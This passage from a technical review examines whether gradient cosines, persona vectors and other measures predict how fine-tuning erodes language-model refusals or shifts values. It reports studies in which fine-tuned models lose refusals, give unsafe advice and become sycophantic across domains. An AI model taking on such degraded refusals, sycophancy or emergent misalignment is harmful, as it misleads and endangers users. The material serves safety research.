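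The routing account mainly describes where refusals break. It does not predict which training examples will break them, and it is compatible with gradient conflict. An example could disrupt the route because its gradient opposes refusal in those few directions.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, argue that refusals are less durable when a model learned them from data that resembles the later fine-tuning task. To test this, they gave base models instruction and safety training. For the safety training, they used either random examples or the ones whose activations were most or least similar to those of the later task's data. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful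 requests for Llama-2 models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

| Model and later task | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before the later task | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, before the later task | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
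| 13B, after SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Hsiung and colleagues also used sets of 1,000 safety examples and two Gemma models. Without added defences, the least similar data produced a safer model than the most similar data in all 16 comparisons on these two tasks. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, but the effect is small compared with the total loss of safety. In the 7B model, unsafe answers after Alpaca training rose by 38 points with the most similar safety data and by 33 with the least similar.

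The largest gap in the table, 10.3 points for the 13B model after SAMSum, also overstates the effect on durability, because the models trained on the two kinds of safety data were already about six points apart before that task. Random data should fall between the most and least similar data, but it did worse than the most similar data in five of the 16 comparisons, all with Alpaca.

Similarity of this kind may mean that the gradients conflict. Gradients combine activations with errors, and the errors for a refusal and an ordinary answer tend to be opposed. The gradients should therefore oppose each other more strongly when the activations are more similar. Hsiung and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this link is untested.

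Springer and colleagues, by contrast, describe the loss of safety as "task-dependent (not similarity based)". They base this on two earlier works rather than a test of their own, and those works give it mixed support. They cite an earlier manuscript by Hsiung and colleagues as evidence that common measures poorly predict a task's effect on safety. But they also cite He and colleagues, whose method finds damaging examples by comparing gradients, which is also a measure of similarity.

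The two claims can be reconciled because they address different questions. Hsiung and colleagues kept the later task fixed and varied the safety data, whereas Springer and colleagues ask why some tasks do more damage than others. On that second question, the results of Hsiung and colleagues favour Springer's side. With the same texts, Alpaca did more damage than SAMSum to the 7B model but far less to the 13B model. Similarity between datasets seems to change the damage by a few points without determining which task is dangerous for a given model.

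### Gradient size instead of direction

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose training examples using only the length of each example's gradient, not its direction. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly and measured attack success.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
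| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median length | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

In a longer experiment, they trained three models on four tasks in turn. Examples with the smallest gradients did even less damage than those near the median, but the models also learned the tasks slightly less well from them. On this evidence, gradient size predicts the loss of refusals better than gradient direction did in the test by Guo and colleagues.

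It is less clear that gradient size is the cause. Answers averaged about 12 tokens in the examples with the largest gradients, 55 in those near the median and 202 in those with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples asked the model to classify something or answer a factual question briefly. Bach and colleagues explain that these models usually give long answers, so a very short target produces a large error. The ranking by gradient size may therefore reflect how far an example departs from the model's usual style. This could explain why Guan and colleagues' score, which adjusts for response length, did so poorly when Wang and colleagues tested it.

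Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which caps the length of each batch's combined gradient. It lowered average attack success in Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples near the median lowered it to 10.2%. They conclude that particular examples cause the problem, not simply gradient size. But clipping is a weak test of this, because their optimiser, a version of Adam, already rescales its steps by the typical size of the gradient, so a cap does little to shorten them. The cap also applies only after the batch's gradients are combined, when examples with long gradients have already outweighed the others.

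They suspect that examples with long gradients pull a model back towards its state before safety training. Models trained on those examples did end up with output probabilities slightly closer to the pretrained model's than models trained on the median examples. The gradients provide weaker support, since their cosine with the direction back to the pretrained model was only about 0.006 across all the weights. Some weights in the last layer gave higher values, which rose modestly with gradient length. But training moves the weights against the gradient, so under the paper's definitions of the two directions, a positive cosine means that training moves the model away from its pretrained state.

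### What a low conflict score leaves open

When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the lowest-conflict examples under the He ranking, attack success rose 14% to 35% less than with random examples. This is the best available estimate of how much of the rise the initial gradient direction accounts for, but it comes from one model family, one dataset and two seeds. It is consistent with the partial improvement that Reddy and colleagues got from the gradient filter behind SafeTulu. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that direction could account for more, but they needed information from other training runs to show it.

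The remaining damage may come from something all the examples share. Every Alpaca example trains the model to start answering as soon as it gets a request. If this weakens refusals, the lowest-ranked examples will weaken them too, because a ranking captures only the differences between examples. Guo and colleagues found a stronger signal for compliance, which would fit this explanation, but they did not test it.

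The score also describes only the first of the 25 steps. Most of the early damage could come from curvature, as in the theory of alignment collapse, and conflict could develop later in the run. A developer who selects low-conflict data can expect somewhat less damage on average, but has to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training.

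## Whole-model averages against layers, heads and shared inputs

Initial gradient conflict accounted for only part of the lost refusals. In Yang and colleagues' curriculum, mathematics improved even though its gradient had weak or negative cosines with the gradients of the other domains. The angle between two gradients may carry little information about transfer, but the usual measurement may also lose information, because it reduces billions of weights to one number and usually compares gradients from different prompts.

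### Cancellation between layers

The dot product of two whole-model gradients is the sum of the dot products in each layer, so agreement in one layer can cancel conflict in another.

| Part of the model | Task A's gradient | Task B's gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Second layer | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 |
| Whole model | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, −0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

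Each layer's gradients have length 1 in this example, so the two layers count equally. In general, a layer counts in proportion to the product of its two gradients' lengths. If both of the first layer's gradients were ten times as long, that layer would count a hundred times as much. The whole-model cosine would then be 0.78, and the conflict in the second layer would barely affect it.

The first-order forecast is still correct when the layers cancel. If a developer takes one step of plain gradient descent on all the weights, the benefit from the first layer offsets the harm from the second, and B's loss stays the same. The zero is misleading when something upsets this balance. Training only the second layer would raise B's loss by 0.8 times the step size, and so would an optimiser that moved the second layer twice as far as the first. The balance could also shift during the run, for instance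 if A's gradient shrank in the first layer before it shrank in the second. Separate cosines for each layer would show that the balance could shift, but not in which direction.

### How close to zero is close?

Unrelated gradients also have cosines near zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the general rule that the cosine of two independent random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size. For a model with four billion weights, that would be about 0.000016. A cosine of 0.01 would look like zero on most graphs but is more than 600 times that size.

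Such a value is less surprising than the number of weights suggests, because real gradients vary in far fewer ways than random vectors do. *AGZO* (2026) found that in GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify sentiment, about ten directions of a layer's input activations typically captured almost all of that layer's gradient. The gradient of an unrelated task is therefore a better baseline than a random vector. In Nadaf's experiment, insecure code scored far higher than a random direction but lower than harmless chat.

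Sampling noise can also hide a real relationship. Researchers estimate gradients from a limited number of examples, and independent noise in the two estimates pulls their cosine towards zero. If the noise in each has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of 0.5 will appear as about 0.05.

### How question answering damaged mathematics

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on four domains in turn. The table gives its scores after each stage.

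| Latest stage of training | Mathematics | Programming | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Programming | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |

The mathematics score fell 6.6 points during training on question answering and another 2.2 during training on creative writing. Yet the whole-model cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout joint training on all four domains. Ding and colleagues conclude that whole-model conflict cannot fully explain the drop. This is plausible, but they measured the cosine in a run that did little damage to mathematics. The score reached 64.8 in that run, not far below the 66.8 it reached when they trained on mathematics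 alone.

They also trained the original model on question answering alone, and its mathematics score rose from 43.2 to 55.3. The same kind of training thus helped a model that had not yet been trained on mathematics and hurt one that had, which is a problem for any fixed measure of similarity between tasks. The result fits the curvature argument, which applies most strongly to abilities a model has already learned.

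To trace the damage, Ding and colleagues examined four models, each trained on a single domain. Training barely changed between 77% and 89% of the weights. When the researchers compared the 10% of neurons in each layer whose weights had changed most, any two domains had at most about a third of them in common. But mathematics and question answering shared about two thirds of their most active neurons, whereas creative writing shared fewer than half of its most active neurons with any other domain. Training on question answering can therefore damage mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics uses, even if mathematics training did not change them. Ding and colleagues call these neurons shared active routes.

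*RAIN-Merging* (2026) proves that perpendicular weight changes can still affect the same outputs. Suppose that an output is the sum of two weights, and that mathematics training adds 1 to the first while later training subtracts 1 from the second. The two changes are perpendicular, yet the second cancels the effect of the first, and measuring the angle between them more precisely would not reveal this. The gradient of the mathematics loss covers both weights, so its dot product with the later change could reveal the harm, unless that gradient had already shrunk to almost zero.

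Two domains that change the same neurons can help or harm each other, so Ding and colleagues also compared the directions of those changes. The changes from programming and mathematics mostly agreed at every depth, which fits the large gain in mathematics from training on programming. The changes from mathematics and question answering opposed each other in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21, much like the two layers in the table above.

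They tested this explanation by taking the model after the question-answering stage and resetting selected neurons to their earlier weights. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, that the stage had changed a lot, and whose changes opposed those from mathematics training. Resetting 1.3% of the model recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy and barely affected question answering, while resetting random neurons recovered none. Recovery was only 9.6% when the neurons' changes didn't have to oppose those from mathematics training. It was still 18.3% when the neurons didn't have to be active in both domains, so the test only weakly supports the idea that shared routes are central. These are single runs, and the full 20.4% amounts to 1.4 points of accuracy, so it is uncertain which criteria matter most. A larger reset, covering 9.8% of the model and including attention weights,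 recovered 57.4%.

Before the question-answering stage, the mathematics loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as strongly along the direction of this larger reset as along comparable random directions. This supports the sceptics' view that a small move can do damage without any first-order conflict. By the end of the stage, the curvature along the same direction was negative, so even a direct measurement of curvature taken before the stage no longer held.

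These results are more useful for explaining damage than for predicting it, because the size and direction of the changes are known only after training. Ding and colleagues also split the gradients from the joint run by layer and module, and found consistent conflict or agreement in some modules. Even in those modules the cosines were small, and the researchers treat them only as a hint about where the interference occurs.

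### Scoring attention heads before safety training

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in different ways. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, try to predict which heads a developer can use for safety training without damaging general ability. For each head, they compare the gradient from 500 harmful prompts with the gradient from 500 MMLU questions:

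conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

This is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. They then switch off each head in turn and record how much the model's MMLU accuracy and refusal rate change. After converting both changes to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, they calculate

sensitivity = exp(rank for accuracy − rank for refusals)

A head at the 90th percentile for accuracy and the 10th for refusals has a sensitivity of 2.2, and one with the opposite ranks has 0.45. The final score is conflict multiplied by sensitivity, so it is highest for heads that matter to general ability and have conflicting gradients.

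The amount of conflict varies between heads, which a whole-model average could hide. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine was −0.26 in the quarter of heads with the most conflict and 0.34 in the quarter with the least. The unweighted average across all heads was less than 0.04.

Cai and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 safety examples, updating only the query weights in either all the heads or a quarter of them. Query weights help determine which tokens a head attends to. In the table, general ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and safety is the average rate of resisting harmful prompts on three tests.

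| Heads trained | Llama, ability | Llama, safety | Qwen, ability | Qwen, safety | Mistral, ability | Mistral, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

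Training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads preserved more ability than training the highest-scoring quarter in every model. But most of the improvement over training all the heads came from training fewer of them. In Llama, training a random quarter preserved 21 points more than training all the heads, and choosing the lowest-scoring quarter added another 3.5. When Cai and colleagues applied gradient surgery to both quarters, the lowest-scoring one still preserved more ability than the highest-scoring one, by 1.6 to 18.5 points.

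Cai and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between a quarter's average score and the ability it lost per point of safety gained. Each correlation uses only four quarters, which would fall into a perfect order by chance one time in 24. The gradient term alone was unreliable. For MMLU losses in Llama, its correlation was −0.13, compared with 0.99 for the combined score. Measuring conflict in each head was therefore not enough without information about what that head does.

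The score also depends on the questions used to calculate it. When Cai and colleagues replaced the MMLU questions with 100 school mathematics problems, training the lowest-scoring quarter of heads reduced Llama's ability the most. They suggest that switching off one head underestimates its role in reasoning because other heads can compensate. When they used 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, Qwen's ability score was 73.9 after training the highest-scoring quarter, nearly equal to the 74.7 after training the lowest-scoring quarter. The method is also slow, since switching off heads and computing gradients takes about a minute per head, or more than 17 hours for Llama's 1,024 heads. That is probably longer than the safety training itself.

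### Do the tasks need the same inputs?

In *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Zhang and Cheng argue that gradients reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share training inputs. Otherwise, a difference between gradients may reflect a difference between the inputs. They tested this on small networks that predict properties of molecules, such as a particular kind of toxicity. They define overlap as the number of molecules with labels for both tasks, divided by the number with labels for either. They measured how related two tasks are by correlating their labels across the shared molecules. They then artificially reduced the overlap and checked how well gradient cosines matched those correlations.

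| Overlap | Correlation between gradient cosines and the yardstick |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

They derive a threshold of about 30% from this and recommend an overlap of at least 40%. On 12 toxicity tasks with complete overlap, the cosine between two tasks' gradients also had a correlation of 0.71 with the improvement from training on both tasks together.

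Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the drop below 40% to the yardstick, which becomes unreliable when few molecules have both labels. They also claim to prove that gradients carry no information about how tasks are related when the overlap is zero, but this cannot hold in general. If someone randomly splits a large dataset for one task into two halves, the halves share no examples, but their gradients will be nearly the same. The proof treats gradients from separate examples as independent. Their sampling noise is independent, but the underlying average gradients may still be similar.

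Evidence from language models also counts against a strict requirement for shared inputs. In the GradSim study, each language had different tweets as inputs, yet gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.70 with transfer. Liu and colleagues used separate prompts for each value, and a gradient method was one of their two best predictors. But that method used gradients with respect to activations at one layer, so the result does not settle the question for gradients of the weights. Zhang and Cheng say the threshold may differ for language tasks, which they did not test.

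This warning still matters for alignment, where the tasks' inputs usually have almost no overlap. Safety data consists largely of harmful requests, and capability data of mathematics problems or factual questions. A gradient combines errors with activations, so a low cosine between the gradients for refusing a dangerous request and for solving an equation may reflect only the difference in subject. Researchers could control for this by using the same prompts for both tasks. For example, for each request in a set of medical questions, they could write one pair of answers that differ in honesty and another that differ in caution. Any difference between the two gradients would then come from the answers.

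Matching the prompts can limit the result to one subject, because two values might have similar gradients on medical questions and conflicting gradients on political ones. A developer would need the matched comparison to find out how the values are related, and separate prompts to find out whether the relationship extends to other subjects.

### What to check in a reported cosine

Researchers can get different cosines for the same two tasks, depending on several choices:

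- Layers: A cosine may cover the whole model or only one part of it. Giordani, for instance, used a single attention layer near the output. In a network trained for classification, *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) found that the average similarity between examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. It recommended the first layer for influence estimates because similar gradients cancel more of each other's effects. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found this measure of cancellation unreliable for choosing layers when filtering many examples.
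- Tokens: *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the safety gradients of both SFT and DPO come mostly from the first tokens of a response. An average over a long response could dilute a conflict at the point where the model decides whether to refuse.
- Loss and examples: SFT and DPO give different gradients for the same preferred answer. The choice of examples matters too. Liu and colleagues' gradient method predicted transfer significantly less well when they used the actual DPO training pairs instead of generic responses for and against each value. They suggest that the generic responses differed more sharply.
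- Centring: *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) subtracts the mean from activations because a shared component inflates their cosines. With gradients, centring can make two similar datasets look opposed.
- Checkpoint: *Select or Project?* (2026) computes gradients at the final, fine-tuned weights, which suits its purpose of explaining a model's outputs. A forecast has to use weights from before the run or from a short warm-up.
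- Optimiser scaling: Adam changes how much each layer counts, so a cosine between raw gradients can have a different sign from one that uses the actual update.

With so many measurements to choose from, a researcher who already knows the outcome can usually find one that fits it. Suppose a model has 36 layers and none of their cosines is related to transfer. If the layers were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one passed a test at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers this figure, but trying several checkpoints and losses raises it again.

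Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their layer for its steering effect on separate questions, not for its results on transfer. They used the same relative depth in larger models. The similarities between persona vectors hardly changed at the other layers they checked, except at the final layer of the Qwen models. This check did not cover their gradient method, which used the layer they had chosen.

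Ding and colleagues identified the conflict in layers 3 to 6 after they knew that mathematics performance had declined. To test whether those layers are useful for forecasting, someone would have to commit to them in advance and use gradients measured before training to predict which of several new domains would damage mathematics performance most.

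## How the predictors compare with each other and with cheaper methods

A correlation of 0.70 for transfer between languages is hard to compare with one of 0.80 for changes across prompts, because the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests five predictors on the same task. It is also the most direct test of beneficial alignment training, because its 66 values are ones a developer would want a model to have.

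### Five predictors on one benchmark

Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values and tested every copy on all 66 values. They didn't train on the other 17 because public preference data had too few examples of them for DPO. They did this with SFT and DPO on each of four base models (Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B), which produced eight tables of measured transfer.

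Each test scenario sets two values against each other. In one, a user wants an immediate yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, so the model must choose between a confident answer and an admission that it depends on local conditions. There are 11,188 scenarios, and a language model scores how well each response supports the value in question. The average over a value's scenarios is the model's adherence to it. If adherence is a before training and a′ afterwards, then

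transfer = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises

transfer = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

This is the transfer score introduced earlier. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. A fall is divided by the starting level, a, so the score can't go below −1. An earlier version of the formula divided both rises and falls by 1 − a, and for Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO it gave one pair of values a score of −6.2. The change made little difference to the rankings, which correlated at 0.98 between the two versions.

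Because every scenario is a conflict between values, when one value's score rises, another's usually falls. The scores therefore describe a model's priorities and might not show a change in how honest it is when nothing competes with honesty.

All five predictors turn each value into a vector and use the cosine between two vectors as the forecast.

| Predictor | Vector for each value |
|---|---|
| Description embedding | A text-embedding model's vector for the value's one-sentence definition |
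| Behaviour embedding | The same text model's vectors for responses that support the value, minus those for responses that oppose it |
| Weight steering | The weights of a copy fine-tuned on supporting responses, minus those of a copy fine-tuned on opposing ones |
| Persona vector | The difference in average activations between supporting and opposing responses |
| Activation gradient | The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over pairs of responses |

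They all use responses that the base model wrote, not the actual training data. For each value, the model was instructed to follow the value or to go against it, and it wrote up to 1,000 responses of each kind.

The two strongest predictors, persona vectors and activation gradients, both use the model's activations and reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with measured transfer. Description embeddings reached 0.05. Behaviour embeddings use the same text model as description embeddings but predicted transfer much better, though not as well as the top two. A good part of the improvement therefore comes from comparing examples of behaviour instead of definitions, which a developer can do without access to the model's internals.

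The gradients in this comparison are taken with respect to activations, not weights. A weight gradient combines an error and an activation. An activation gradient keeps only the error, and a persona vector keeps roughly only the activation. Liu and colleagues did not test the two factors together, so their result is only weak evidence about cosines between weight gradients. Weight steering is the closest to such a test, because it compares how the weights moved in short fine-tuning runs. It was less accurate than the two leading methods, although it requires two such runs per value. This counts against the idea that a developer could predict transfer between values better by following the weights further into training, at least with a single cosine for the whole model.

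### What a correlation of 0.45 is worth

Suppose a developer picks two pairs of values at random and wants to know which pair will show more transfer. If the cosines and the transfer scores are both roughly normally distributed, a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.45 will identify the right pair about 65% of the time. Description embeddings would do so about 52% of the time, and random guessing 50%.

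Finding the worst side effect is harder. Under the same assumption, the value that a training run harms most would be among the ten lowest-ranked of the other 65 only about half the time. The ranking can help a developer decide which values to test first, but it is too weak to justify skipping the rest.

Even this may be optimistic for a developer who has already decided which value to train. Liu and colleagues calculated the correlation over all pairs of values at once, so a method can score higher by detecting that some values generally transfer more than others. The developer needs to rank the side effects of a single training run, and the correlation within one run could be lower. A common factor may also account for some of the 0.45 correlation, as refusal did in the study of Olmo's values, because many of the 66 values concern when to help and when to hold back.

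A cosine also gives the same prediction in both directions, so it cannot capture transfer that runs mostly one way. The ceiling of 0.89, which is the correlation between the transfer scores and a symmetrised version of themselves, makes this problem look smaller than it is. If symmetrising means averaging each score with the one for the opposite direction, the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated, because half of each average is the score itself. A ceiling of 0.89 then implies that the two directions correlate at only about 0.58. Measurement noise accounts for some of the difference between directions, and one-way transfer for the rest. A developer could try to capture one-way transfer by steering the original model with one value's vector and measuring the effect on another value, much as Zhao and Zhong did for colours and animals, since that effect can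 differ between the two directions.

### Sets of values

Developers normally train a model on many values together, so Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values and tested whether the similarity of the values in a set predicted how firmly the model would hold to them. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its values' persona vectors. To test how firmly the model held to its values, they inserted an earlier reply that went against one of them, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. A robust model returns to its values instead of continuing to go against them.

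The rank correlation with robustness was 0.43 for coherence calculated from persona vectors and 0.12 for coherence calculated from description embeddings. With 64 sets, 0.12 is indistinguishable from chance. Two other measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 with persona-vector coherence, but a model also scores higher on these measures if it follows its values more often in the first place.

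Liu and colleagues drew equal numbers of sets from four bands of coherence, so the sets varied more than a random selection would. This makes a relationship easier to detect, but the relationship may be weaker among the sets a developer would seriously consider. The test also measures how well a model keeps the values it was trained on, so it adds little evidence about transfer to other values.

Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors from one Olmo model to sort 266 values into four groups, which roughly cover personal relationships, rigour, the welfare of society, and professional integrity. They checked whether training on values from the same group had similar side effects in their eight experiments. The grouping beat random groups by 2.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.62 for an existing taxonomy based on theories of human values and 0.95 for one based on the wording of the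 values. Persona vectors therefore carry some information about transfer even when they are used only to sort values into four groups.

### Trial runs on another model

A developer can also forecast a run by trying it on another model first. In Liu and colleagues' eight tables of measured transfer, the results for any two models with the same type of training had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. For example, the results of DPO on Olmo-3-7B had a correlation of 0.93 with those on Olmo-3-32B. On the bell-curve assumption, the smaller model's results would put two pairs of values in the right order about 88% of the time. The smaller model needs about a fifth as much computation per training example.

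The trial has to resemble the planned run. The correlation between SFT and DPO was only 0.58 to 0.69, even when both started from the same model family. The two methods also used different data, so it is unclear whether the method or the data mattered more. This is a problem for forecasts from generic responses, which don't account for either.

Some of the agreement between models may come from the benchmark. All the models were tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judge, and some values may be easy to shift whatever the training. Another model's results would reflect these effects, but a cosine between two values would not. Still, the gap between 0.45 and roughly 0.9 is large, and a developer who wants to know how a particular model will do on particular tests may not care where the accuracy comes from.

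A smaller pilot, described in *may research note*, found a narrower gap. It used DPO to train models on nine rules, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona-vector similarity correlated at about 0.32 with measured transfer in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, compared with about 0.63 for results from training a related model. Repeating the experiment with different splits of the data gave a correlation of about 0.8, so noise alone kept any forecast's correlation well below 1. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 72 pairs of different rules.

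The pilot also tried a substitute that needs no training. The researchers prompted the model to follow one rule, then measured how well it followed the other eight. The changes in adherence were significantly correlated with those from DPO. Unlike a cosine, this method can predict that one rule affects a second differently from how the second affects the first. It also produces behaviour that a developer can inspect. It works poorly with a model that mostly ignores such instructions, which was a problem with Qwen-2.5-7B.

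### Forecasting from a particular dataset

A cosine between honesty and caution predicts how honesty training in general will affect caution, but a real dataset may affect many values at once. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares three methods for forecasting a particular dataset's effect on 265 values. One represents each training example by an activation gradient, another by a difference in activations, and the third by a difference in text embeddings. Each method averages its vectors over the dataset and measures how far the average points along each value's vector. The researchers rank the 265 results to produce a forecast, then compare it with changes measured on nearly 44,000 questions.

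Most of the correlations were positive. Activation differences gave the most consistent results, doing better than text embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. On a dataset of buggy code, text embeddings failed to predict that some safety-related values would decline, because the requests looked harmless. Activation differences still gave a moderate correlation there. In the bad-advice experiments, the text classifier WildGuard was also less useful than influence estimates for choosing which examples to remove.

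These forecasts take little compute, because a random 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole. But they only provide rankings. The value vectors share a large component that many datasets point along, so a positive result for honesty doesn't mean that honesty will increase. The method also didn't predict how openly misaligned Llama models would become after training on bad advice. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Refusal probably accounted for most of the 0.741 that Sun and colleagues reached for DPO, but the values also have other things in common. When the researchers built a version of the test without refusals, many values still rose and fell together, though less closely.

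### From the training domain to other domains

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast transfer from behaviour alone. If a model trained on unsafe medical advice now gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions, they ask how often it will do so on questions about home repairs. They found that the two rates lie close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The line is

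probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the training domain)

where α is the intercept and β is the slope. The table gives the predicted rates elsewhere for two hypothetical lines, both with an intercept of −0.3.

| Rate in the training domain | Predicted rate elsewhere, slope 0.7 | Predicted rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% |
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 90% | 72% | 58% |
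| 98% | 87% | 70% |

Researchers fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples, the LoRA rank and other settings. For each of the 14 pairs of domains in their main analysis, a single line fitted to the results from all five models had an R² of at least 0.9.

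The high R² is less surprising given that the learning rates ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.01. Some runs barely changed the model and others changed it completely, and almost any two effects of training would rise together over such a range. The more useful finding is that different models lie near the same line, because a developer could fit the line on existing models and apply it to a new one.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by holding out one model, fitting the line to the other four and predicting the held-out model's rates. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. An R² of 0 means a forecast does no better than always guessing the held-out model's average rate, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice fell below 0. The forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points for both traits. They are accurate enough to tell apart a run that leaves 10% of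 answers unsafe and one that leaves 60%, but not to certify that a rate is below 5%.

The method also requires a developer to train and test several models for every pair of domains, then train the new model and measure its behaviour in the training domain. By that stage, testing the other domain directly would take only a few hundred more answers. The line is more useful before training if the developer already has a target rate for the behaviour. Someone planning to train until 95% of answers show the behaviour could use the line to find the predicted rate in the other domain without running anything new. The held-out tests used rates measured after training, so they do not include the error from missing that target.

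It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond neighbouring kinds of advice. The judge in this study counted any potentially dangerous advice as unsafe. On a large sample of medical and home-repair answers, it classed 25.4% as unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the stricter standard for misalignment that Betley and colleagues used. The linear relationship held under both standards. But in models trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no correlation between progress on the task and alignment elsewhere, so a line fitted to advice may not describe transfer between less similar tasks. Both traits were undesirable, and nobody has fitted these lines to honesty or caution.

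### Changing the slope

Most training settings moved the models along the line without changing it much. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning also differed by at most 0.13. Such settings reduced unsafe advice in other domains mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training domain.

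Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. For transfer from medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the bottom three layers and 0.37 when they trained the top three. Training the top layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

A lower slope matters mainly after a model has learned the behaviour well, as the table of hypothetical lines suggests. To check this, Mukherjee and colleagues compared training the bottom layers with training the top layers, matching runs that had nearly equal rates of unsafe advice in the training domain. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the top layers lowered the rate in other domains by a median of only 2 percentage points. When both runs gave unsafe answers to at least half of the training-domain questions, the median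 reduction was 28 points.

Unlike unsafe advice, sycophancy appeared in other domains at almost the same rate as in the training domain, whichever layers were trained. Improvements on a benign task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, carried over less when training changed only later layers, as unsafe advice did. The effect of depth therefore depends on the behaviour, and harmfulness alone does not determine it.

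The reason is unknown. When Mukherjee and colleagues steered the original model's activations instead of training it, unsafe advice was most common after steering at a middle layer, and the slope did not fall steadily with depth. Knowing where a persona vector has the strongest effect is therefore not enough to predict which layers will spread the behaviour during training. A single whole-model cosine cannot predict this either, because it is the same whichever layers the developer trains. Computing the cosine over only the trained layers might help, but Mukherjee and colleagues measured no gradients.

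### Training a model to predict its own generalisation

Another approach uses a language model to make the forecast instead of analyzing gradients or activations. The simplest version puts some training examples in the model's prompt and asks it a question from another domain. This does not work well for emergent misalignment, which appears when a model trains on bad examples but not when they are only in its prompt. A group of researchers therefore trained a model to predict, from examples in its prompt, the effects of training on them.

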